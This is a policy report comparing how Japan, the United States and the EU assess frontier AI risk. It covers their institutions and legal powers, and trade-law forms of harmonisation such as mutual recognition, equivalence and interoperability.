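# Harmonising AI risk assessment rules between Japan, the United States and the European Union

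## The three bodies and the rules behind them

A company that develops advanced AI usually offers the same model in many countries, and governments want to know what harm that model could do. The standard way to find out is a risk assessment, in which the developer identifies the harms an AI system might cause, estimates how likely and severe they are, and judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds mitigations, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Much of the evidence for a risk assessment comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

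Japan, the United States and the European Union all want developers to assess AI risks, and each has a public body with technical staff who study or test advanced models. These are the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The three bodies belong to the same international network and share what they learn about testing. However, the rules in each jurisdiction developed separately, so a developer that meets one set cannot assume that it meets the other two. Harmonisation means making the rules the same, or close enough that meeting one set meets the others.

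The three bodies have different legal powers. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, examine its model and fine it. CAISI and J-AISI can do none of this, and companies work with them by choice. Any common rule would therefore be binding on developers in Europe but voluntary in Japan and the United States, unless those countries changed their laws.

### Japan

The Japanese government set up J-AISI in February 2024 in response to the Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Safety Summit in Britain, both held in 2023. In the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries, chaired by Japan, agreed principles for developers of advanced AI. In an overview of its work, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) describes itself as the third institute of its kind, after the British and American ones.

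Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is more a joint project of the Japanese state than an agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the foreign and defence ministries and the National Police Agency, as do five technical and research organisations. The secretariat is inside one of those five, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council under the Cabinet Office handles government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under J-AISI's director handles the institute's projects. Many of the staff are on loan from ministries and private companies. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance group Sompo and still held a senior post there in August 2025.

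The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The report also explains why growth is hard. AI specialists are scarce, and civil-service terms of employment make them harder to attract. The partner organisations also have different information-management policies and several layers of governance above them, so J-AISI struggles to respond quickly.

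J-AISI studies AI safety for the government, develops evaluation methods, helps to draft standards and brings together industry and researchers. Companies can choose whether to use its guides and free testing software. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American developer Anthropic in October 2025, but as of March 2026 its ability to test the most advanced models itself was still mostly a plan. According to the same report, it was about to "start building" an environment for third-party evaluation.

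The law behind it is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, usually called the AI Promotion Act. The government promulgated it on 4 June 2025 and brought it fully into force on 1 September 2025. The Act calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy on AI, but it contains no fines and does not oblige developers to submit models for testing. Article 16 comes closest to supervision, since it has the government look into cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance, advice and information. J-AISI intends to give these inquiries technical support, for example on deepfakes and copyright infringement, but the government conducts them. An inquiry can lead to a penalty only if another law, such as the copyright or privacy statutes, provides one. For everyday practice, the government relies on its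 AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary document that J-AISI helps to keep up to date.

The Act also requires a national plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The plan calls for fundamentally strengthening J-AISI, with an immediate expansion to about twice its current staff, technical evaluation of AI models and closer study of the risks that AI poses. Three months later J-AISI still had about 30 people, so the expansion had not yet happened. Doubling its staff would make it about the same size as CAISI but give it no new legal power, and it would still need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

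### The United States

The American body has changed its name once, and possibly twice. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it CAISI, according to a hearing briefing by the House Science Committee (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The bills and testing agreements of 2026 use the name CAISI.

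CAISI's job changed along with its name. Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and research, and asked it to run unclassified evaluations of models, focusing on threats to national security such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It tests foreign models as well as American ones.

The Commerce Department's June 2025 announcement also charged CAISI with representing American interests abroad and guarding against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technology by foreign governments. The department did not name the EU, but no other foreign jurisdiction in this comparison has binding rules for American frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at the time). When CAISI staff meet European colleagues, their job is therefore both to agree on how to measure what a model can do and to shield American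 companies from European rules that Washington considers excessive. These tasks can be compatible, because agreeing on a test does not oblige anyone to run it, but the second limits what CAISI could sign.

CAISI has about 60 staff by J-AISI's count. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's institute has almost six times as much money. No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, and nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

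CAISI has agreements with AI developers. In May 2026 it announced that it would test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before release, and the Miami Herald noted that its 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's directives. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

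CAISI had other setbacks in 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's newly chosen head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June, reports emerged that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results for frontier models, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, raised the matter with two senior White House officials. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News says officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. Transformer's sources say that testing continues and that CAISI has some of the best technical people in Washington. The halt in publication matters more to foreign partners than the turnover in leadership, because J-AISI and the AI Office can learn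 little from evaluations whose results stay inside the US government.

#### Federal action in 2026

The main federal measure on frontier models is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns cybersecurity above all, and it works in steps:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
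- The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together pick trusted partners who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

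Nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a new model. The order does not mention CAISI, but it gives CAISI's parent, NIST, a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of the tasks resemble those in President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump had rescinded.

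On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, a White House official said that the voluntary AI safety tests were final. The official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released the framework. Secrecy may make sense for tests of offensive hacking, since a published test would also serve as a set of instructions, but secret tests are among the hardest for another country to match.

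The US system is not entirely voluntary. During 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on the Anthropic models, but according to Transformer, the outcome came from a contest between advisers who had influence with the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days beforehand, but in Transformer's account it had little influence on the decision. The federal government can therefore stop a model when it wants to, but it has no published procedure for deciding when to do so, which leaves developers unable to prepare a risk assessment for that decision.

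On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. A larger draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors of frontier models. Companies would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Transformer judged that this provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance in the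 present Congress.

The White House has had its own legislative framework since March 2026. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists topics including child protection, creators, free speech and the workforce, but not the safety testing of frontier models. In November the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026). Democrats take over the majority in January 2027.

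#### California and New York

The binding American rules on frontier safety come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely resembles California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later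 ones.

Both states rely on disclosure. A company chooses its own method of assessing risk, and the law requires it to publish that method and follow it. Neither state approves models before release. Because many of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, that state's law covers most of the companies that matter to regulators in Japan and the EU.

These laws may not last. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It sets up a federal task force to challenge such laws in court and threatens states that have "onerous" ones with the loss of some federal funding, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, who expect the order to face legal hurdles. A president cannot repeal a state statute; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, such as the three-year override. A foreign government wanting to align with "the American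 rules" would have to choose between federal rules that bind nobody and state rules that the federal government is trying to remove.

### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the AI Office while the AI Act, which the office now enforces, was still a proposal. It placed the office in the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. The office was to build tools and benchmarks for evaluating models, investigate possible infringements, and help to draw up codes of practice. It was also to promote "the Union approach to trustworthy AI" abroad. CAISI, which belongs to the same network, is instructed to guard against foreign regulation, so the two bodies have more or less opposite briefs.

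J-AISI's report puts the AI Office's staff at about 60. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. J-AISI's figure probably leaves out units with other work, such as promoting AI research and industry. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) counts 71 people in the two most relevant units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. The specialist teams in Tokyo, Washington and Brussels are therefore closer in size than the totals suggest, with between 30 and 60 people each. The office has no separate budget. Its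 founding decision drew its staff from within the department and its running costs from an existing EU technology programme.

#### The two tracks of the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers anyone who puts AI on the EU market, including American and Japanese developers. It has two tracks, which differ in what they regulate, who supervises them and when they start to apply.

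One track covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished applications classed as high-risk because of their use. The Act lists some of these uses, including recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a machine. The provider must manage the system's risks and then complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the product meets the legal requirements before sale. For some products, an independent testing organisation must take part. National authorities in the member states do most of the supervising.

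The other track covers general-purpose AI models, the EU's legal term for models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission that they are developing one, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks, which in the Act means large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of the relevant providers follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Commission alone supervises this track,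 through the AI Office.

CAISI's work, and the frontier testing that J-AISI hopes to do, correspond to the second track. Neither body has a comparable role for high-risk systems, so an agreement among the three would leave much of the AI Act unaffected.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

Duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The office can now require information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to mitigate a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines for breaches of these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

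Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI, and notes that an evaluation can extend to a model's source code. That seems right on paper, but the office has not rushed to use them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues, in which the office and a provider go through how the company assesses and reduces its risks, as the first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. For a developer, such a dialogue may not feel very different from a voluntary exchange with CAISI, except that the office can use its formal powers if the dialogue fails.

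A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies.

#### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has delayed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products.

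The lawmakers' reason, given in the preamble, is that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply, and member states had not set up the authorities and testing organisations that would check compliance. Companies would have faced legal requirements without an agreed way to meet them. The delay complicates harmonisation because other countries have no finished European standard to match, but there is still time to influence the one being prepared.

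The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, but it expanded the AI Office's powers. When the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and an application built on it, the office now has exclusive supervision of the application too, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. It also has exclusive supervision of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission is responsible for any third-party conformity assessment that these systems need before sale. A company like OpenAI or Google, which sells assistants built on its own models, therefore deals mainly with one European supervisor instead of 27 national ones. So would any foreign government that wanted to negotiate over how Europe treats those assistants. According to the preamble, the Commission should give the office enough money and permanent technical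 staff for this work, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

The dates in the table take in the changes of July 2026, including those that the European Commission listed in its August announcement.

| Date | What applies under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
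| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's enforcement powers over those providers; duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2026) |
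| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2027) |

### Powers compared

In Japan and the United States, any power to compel a developer lies outside the body that understands the models best (see the last row of the table).

| | J-AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2024 | 2023, under another name; present mandate from June 2025 | January 2024 |
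| Place in government | Secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency; policy from the Cabinet Office and ministries | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Staff | About 30 (March 2026) | About 60 | More than 140, over 40 of them in AI safety |
| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes, from providers of general-purpose models |
| Can it insist on testing a model? | No | No, only by agreement | Yes |
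| Can it order mitigation or withdrawal? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it fine? | No | No | Yes, up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for general-purpose models |
| Who else can compel developers? | Ministries and courts, under other laws | Commerce Department, through export controls; California, and New York from 2027 | National authorities, for most high-risk systems |

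## What harmonisation can mean

Officials who call for harmonised AI rules may want anything from a single shared law to a table showing compliance lawyers which provisions correspond. Trade negotiators have developed more exact terms over decades of trying to get the same medicines, radios and boats approved by different national regulators, and these terms apply fairly well to AI. According to the OECD's 2013 review *International Regulatory Co-operation*, governments have shifted from complete harmonisation to more flexible arrangements, without a clear understanding of what each one costs or achieves.

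### Five forms of alignment

In descending order of what they ask of a government, the main forms are identical rules, equivalence, mutual recognition, interoperability and crosswalks.

With identical rules, governments replace their separate requirements with one text that none can change alone. The AI Act is such a text, and it applies in all 27 EU member states. The EU can do this because the Commission oversees compliance and a common court interprets the text. Countries without shared institutions can adopt the same rules through an international body, as the EU and the United States have done for ships' equipment by following the International Maritime Organization.

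Equivalence leaves both sets of rules in place. One government studies the other's rules, formally decides that they protect people as well as its own do, and then accepts compliance with them in place of compliance with its own. The decision is one-way, so the EU could accept Japan's rules without Japan accepting the EU's. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) points out that this decision remains at the importing country's discretion.

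Under mutual recognition, each side accepts tests or certificates issued on the other's territory, but the testers apply the rules of the market where the product will be sold. For example, a laboratory in Osaka can check a radio against European requirements, and the radio can then enter the EU without a second check. Each side keeps its own requirements and accepts only that the other's laboratories are competent to apply them.

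Mutual recognition has a stronger meaning inside the EU and between Australia and New Zealand. There, a shop may sell most goods that are lawful in a partner country, even if the two countries' technical rules differ. In effect, each country treats the others' rules as equivalent to its own. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only these two examples, both between economies with exceptionally close ties.

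*Interoperability in AI Governance* (Onikepe, 2024) states that interoperability has no agreed meaning in AI policy. It quotes a definition from a UN expert network that covers processes, activities and agreed ways to communicate. That definition excludes very little. A narrower definition, which is easier to test, is that rules are interoperable if they differ but a company can use the same evidence under all of them.

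Medicines regulation meets that definition. Drug companies can send the same core dossier, called the Common Technical Document, to regulators in the EU, Japan and the United States. Each regulator also requires its own local paperwork and makes its own decision. The forum that developed the dossier dates from around 1990, and Correia de Brito and colleagues describe forums of this kind as extremely slow.

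A crosswalk is a table that matches the terms or requirements of one framework with those of another. It has no legal effect, and anyone who has read both documents closely can draw one up. Japan and the United States have made crosswalks between their AI guidance documents.

| Form | What must be the same | Who must consent | Must a law change? | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | The requirements, and ideally their interpretation | Every legislature or other rule-maker involved | Yes, wherever existing rules differ | One set of requirements |
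| Equivalence | The level of protection, but not the wording | The government that grants it | Often in the country seeking approval, to close gaps | Compliance at home also counts abroad |
| Mutual recognition | The competence of the testing bodies | Both governments, and in practice their regulators | Rarely the safety rules; sometimes the rules on who may test | Local testing for a foreign market |
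| Interoperability | The definitions, methods and format of the evidence | The agencies that receive the evidence | Usually not, unless a statute prescribes a format | One file of evidence |
| Crosswalk | Nothing | Only whoever draws it up | No | Less time spent comparing documents |

Governments can combine these forms. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a transatlantic consumer coalition, explains that mutual recognition may rest on identical rules, on equivalence or on the importing country's own standards. The combination matters because agreements built on rules that already match have worked much better than agreements meant to overcome differences between rules.

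### The record in product testing

The EU and the United States negotiated for four years before they concluded the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* in 1998. Business leaders had lobbied for it under the motto "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", but its annexes cover only six sectors and the two sides' standards stay separate.

Japan's agreement with the EU was its first of this kind. It took effect in January 2002 and covers four sectors, according to *日EC相互承認協定（MRA）について* (2016), a briefing by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The table combines the findings of Correia de Brito and colleagues with later information on medicines from the European Medicines Agency's page *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*.

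| Sector | EU–US | EU–Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Working since December 2000 | In use |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Working since December 2000 | Not covered |
| Electrical products | Never worked | Formally in operation, but apparently without any designated testing bodies as of 2016 |
| Recreational craft | Worked from 2000 to 2006 | Not covered |
| Manufacturing of medicines | Stalled at first; working for most human medicines since July 2019 and for veterinary products since May 2026 | Working since 2004, extended in 2018 |
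| Medical devices | Defunct since 2003 | Not covered |
| Safety data on chemicals | Not covered | Covered |

In 2003 the working EU–US annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had intended to cover. Much of the trouble came from agencies that had to carry out a deal they had not made. For electrical products, this was OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. European governments sent it applications for testing bodies from 15 member states, largely in languages other than English. OSHA rejected some of them over language and missing information, insisted on inspecting laboratories itself and began to charge a fee. The Commission thought this violated the agreement, under which OSHA was supposed to rely on European authorities for inspections. Nobody has ever used the annex, although neither side cancelled it.

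The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was just as reluctant over medicines. It wanted to examine each member state's inspection system, and the three-year trial period ended without success. A revised arrangement took effect in 2017, and the FDA recognised the last member state, Slovakia, in July 2019 (EUbusiness, *EU, US agree pharmaceuticals mutual recognition*, 2019). European importers no longer have to retest each batch of most American medicines if they verify that the manufacturer tested it in the United States. Reaching this point took 21 years from the original agreement, even though both sides already had strict laws and experienced inspectors.

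The annex on recreational craft covered safety, and it worked until the EU revised its boat rules to include noise and exhaust emissions. Nobody has used the annex since 2006. AI rules change much faster than boat rules, as the past two years in all three jurisdictions have shown, so an AI agreement tied to particular requirements could be out of date before anyone used it.

In 2004 the Commission decided that it was not worth negotiating more agreements of this type unless the underlying rules were aligned first. It also wanted the agencies that would carry out the agreements to be interested. The EU–US agreement on marine equipment, signed that year, met the first condition because both sides already followed the same international rules. This made the agreement, which covers some 49 types of equipment, relatively easy to conclude.

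#### Japan's quieter experience

The EU–Japan agreement has had fewer public disputes, but companies use only parts of it. *Decision No 1/JP/2018 of the Joint Committee* (2018), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, records that the committee was still registering testing bodies for telecoms equipment in April 2018. Telecoms was the only sector of the agreement in which respondents to the European Commission's *Survey on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs)* (2023) held a designation. The survey had 59 replies, from about 6 percent of EU testing bodies, so it is only a rough guide. Of the sectors in the agreement, electrical products interested respondents most, which suggests that there is demand for that annex even though it is unused.

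In 2018, the EU and Japan extended their mutual recognition agreement to sterile medicines, biological medicines and active ingredients. They had first concluded that their inspection systems were equivalent, according to *EU Japan expand mutual recognition agreement*, by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A clause quoted by European Accreditation allows them to extend the agreement to more products and rules, so they could add a sector without a new treaty framework.

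The chemicals annex to the EU-Japan mutual recognition agreement may be the best model for AI. European authorities accept safety data from approved Japanese laboratories without repeating the tests, but they decide for themselves what the data mean for the chemical's use in Europe. Under a similar agreement for AI, governments would accept the quality of each other's evaluations but judge the risk for themselves.

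#### What mutual recognition can save

Mutual recognition removes procedural obstacles to product certification, and there is some good evidence that exporters often face them. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* describes a survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, in which companies reported over 2,300 problems with certification. More than 90 percent of these involved procedural obstacles rather than an inability to meet the foreign standard. However, Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between rules, which an ordinary mutual recognition agreement does not remove. For a frontier AI developer, differences in what the three jurisdictions require it to test probably matter more than access to a local laboratory, because it can run most tests on its own computers.

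Mutual recognition is still politically popular. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), issued that August, the two sides said they intended to recognise each other's car standards and promised to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. The plan for cars is closer to equivalence, as defined above, because it covers standards and not just tests. They also confirmed that American testing bodies can check radio equipment against the EU's cybersecurity requirements under the old telecoms annex. This is the closest existing arrangement to one for software risks, although it covers devices. In June 2026 the EU adopted two regulations to carry out the tariff commitments, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026), but the promises on standards and cybersecurity need separate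 agreements.

### Equivalence in data protection

Data protection is the best-known use of equivalence among the three jurisdictions. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. The Commission can lift most of these restrictions for a country by finding that its data protection is "adequate", which the EU's Court of Justice interprets to mean essentially equivalent to the EU's own.

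In January 2019 the EU and Japan approved each other's data protection systems at the same time, each by its own decision under its own law. Companies could then send personal data in both directions without special contracts. The two laws still differed, but Japan had closed the most important gaps by adopting supplementary rules for data from the EU. These rules bind Japanese companies, and Japan's privacy regulator can enforce them.

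The EU and the United States have set up three successive arrangements for transferring personal data from Europe to America. The Court of Justice struck down the first, Safe Harbour, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both cases arose from complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The court objected mainly that American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data without sufficient safeguards or legal remedies. The Commission approved the third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*).

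The framework faced another challenge in 2026, after the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework against American companies. noyb, the privacy group founded by Schrems, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling had major implications for transfers. EU and US officials disagreed, saying in November that they were confident the framework was still valid (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Their confidence is some evidence that it is, but officials also defended the two earlier arrangements that the EU's Court of Justice struck down.

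Japan had a general privacy law and an independent regulator, and it filled the gaps with binding rules. The American arrangements relied more on promises by the executive branch and by companies that chose to join. An equivalence decision on AI would face the same difficulty with both countries. The US federal arrangements for frontier models are voluntary, and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business lack the legal force of its privacy law, so Japan's success with data does not show that it would succeed with AI.

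Even a successful decision needs to be reviewed, because it depends on a foreign law that can change. In late 2025 Japan's privacy regulator was considering whether to let companies share personal data without consent for low-risk statistical purposes, including AI development, according to *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a paper by Hiroki Habuka for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Such a change may well be compatible with the EU's decision, but the Commission would have to check.

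### One model and one file of results

Suppose a developer has one new model and one file of test results, covering how much the model can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks and how reliably its safeguards work. The developer wants to satisfy Japan, the United States and the European Union, although only the EU can fine it for falling short. If their rules are not aligned at all, the developer may have to run similar tests three times and write three reports.

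A crosswalk would save the developer some reading by showing where a passage in its Japanese report answers an American question, so that it could reuse the passage. The developer would still have to repeat any test that the three bodies define differently, write three reports and go through three reviews.

Interoperability would save much more. The developer could run most tests once and send the same file to all three bodies if they agreed on what a usable test record contains, such as the exact model version, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the scoring method. The developer would still have to argue to each body that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the EU might require a mitigation that the United States considers unnecessary. The classified American cyber tests would also remain separate.

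Mutual recognition requires more of governments than interoperability does, yet it would help this developer less. A laboratory in Japan could test the model against EU requirements, but if the American requirements differed, the model would need another set of tests for the United States. Mutual recognition agreements between governments apply to products that an outside body must check before sale, as Correia de Brito and colleagues explain, but the AI Act does not require such a check for general-purpose models, and nor does Japan or the US federal government. A company selling certain high-risk AI systems would have more to gain, since those do need outside assessment and the AI Act has a provision on foreign assessment bodies.

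Equivalence would let a developer follow only one jurisdiction's rules, provided the others had approved those rules as equivalent. Full coverage would take six decisions, because each of the three jurisdictions would have to approve the rules of the other two. If the EU approved Japan's rules but not those of the United States, a developer following the American approach would still need a full EU assessment. The European Commission would also have to explain how voluntary guidance protects people as effectively as duties backed by fines, and it is hard to see how it could do so today.

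With identical rules, the developer would carry out one assessment and write one report, but would still have to file it three times and answer three sets of questions. The AI Office, CAISI and J-AISI might also judge the report differently, because they have no common court to define "acceptable". Real uniformity would need a shared way to settle disagreements as well as a shared text, and none of the three governments has offered to give up that much control.

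### Pluralistic interoperability

In his CSIS paper, Habuka proposes a different aim, "pluralistic interoperability". Countries would keep rules that reflect their own values and legal traditions, and connect them through shared principles, reporting and technical standards. He presents this as Japan's approach and contrasts it with an American effort to spread the current administration's values through AI exports and standards. The US action plan of July 2025, for instance, called for removing references to diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

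Habuka finds that Japan and the EU both expect developers to manage risks, keep documentation and be transparent, and that the steps in the Japanese guidelines largely match those in the AI Act. But in the EU, failing to follow a required process can itself lead to enforcement, whereas in Japan the process is voluntary and enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred. Habuka also sees a cultural difference behind the EU's special rules for AI that evaluates people or infers their emotions, since he thinks Japan is more comfortable with a "horizontal relationship" between humans and AI. That explanation is speculative, and the EU's long tradition of regulating products before sale could account for much of the difference on its own.

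For test evidence, pluralistic interoperability can fairly be read as a weak form of harmonisation, chosen because the stronger forms are out of reach. Supporters of identical rules and pluralists would both want a test of an AI model's biological weapons abilities done in Tokyo to be usable in Brussels, and neither has any reason to value three incompatible ways of measuring the same ability.

Harmonisation and pluralistic interoperability differ on what to do with the results. If the EU and Japan could agree without practical difficulty on one rule for AI that infers employees' emotions, a supporter of harmonisation would accept it, but a pluralist might refuse. In Habuka's view, neither approach is inherently more correct and the countries are entitled to differ. For judgements like this, pluralistic interoperability is a different goal, and reaching it would permanently leave developers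 with different obligations across jurisdictions.

Interoperability has not yet had a hard test. Habuka's main example of success is the Hiroshima AI Process, but its principles and code of conduct are voluntary, so no government had to accept foreign evidence in place of something its own law required. A Japanese developer that follows its national guidelines is acting lawfully in Japan, but it still breaks EU law if it lacks a document the AI Act requires. Interoperability can make that document easier to produce, perhaps from records the developer already keeps, but the AI Office can still fine the company for not having it.

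## What each jurisdiction counts as a risk

Sharing test results between Japan, the United States and the European Union helps only if officials in all three are concerned about the same harms. All three define risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. They differ in which harms they count and in what they examine, which can be a finished product, the model inside it, or a threat to the country.

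### Three definitions

The AI Act has the most formal definition. It defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of ..." (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition in the EU's general product safety law (reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry) is almost the same, differing mainly in that it refers to a hazard causing the harm.

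Japan's guidance is less precise. The *AI Guidelines for Business* (March 2026 edition), from the communications and economy ministries (MIC and METI), has no entry for risk in its list of terms. It explains the level of risk in passing, as the "impact and probability of hazards".

In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) shortens these to likelihood and impact.

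| | How likely? | How bad? | Of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Probability | Severity | Harm |
| AI RMF | Probability, or likelihood | Magnitude, or impact | An event and its consequences |
| AI Guidelines for Business | Probability | Impact | Hazards |

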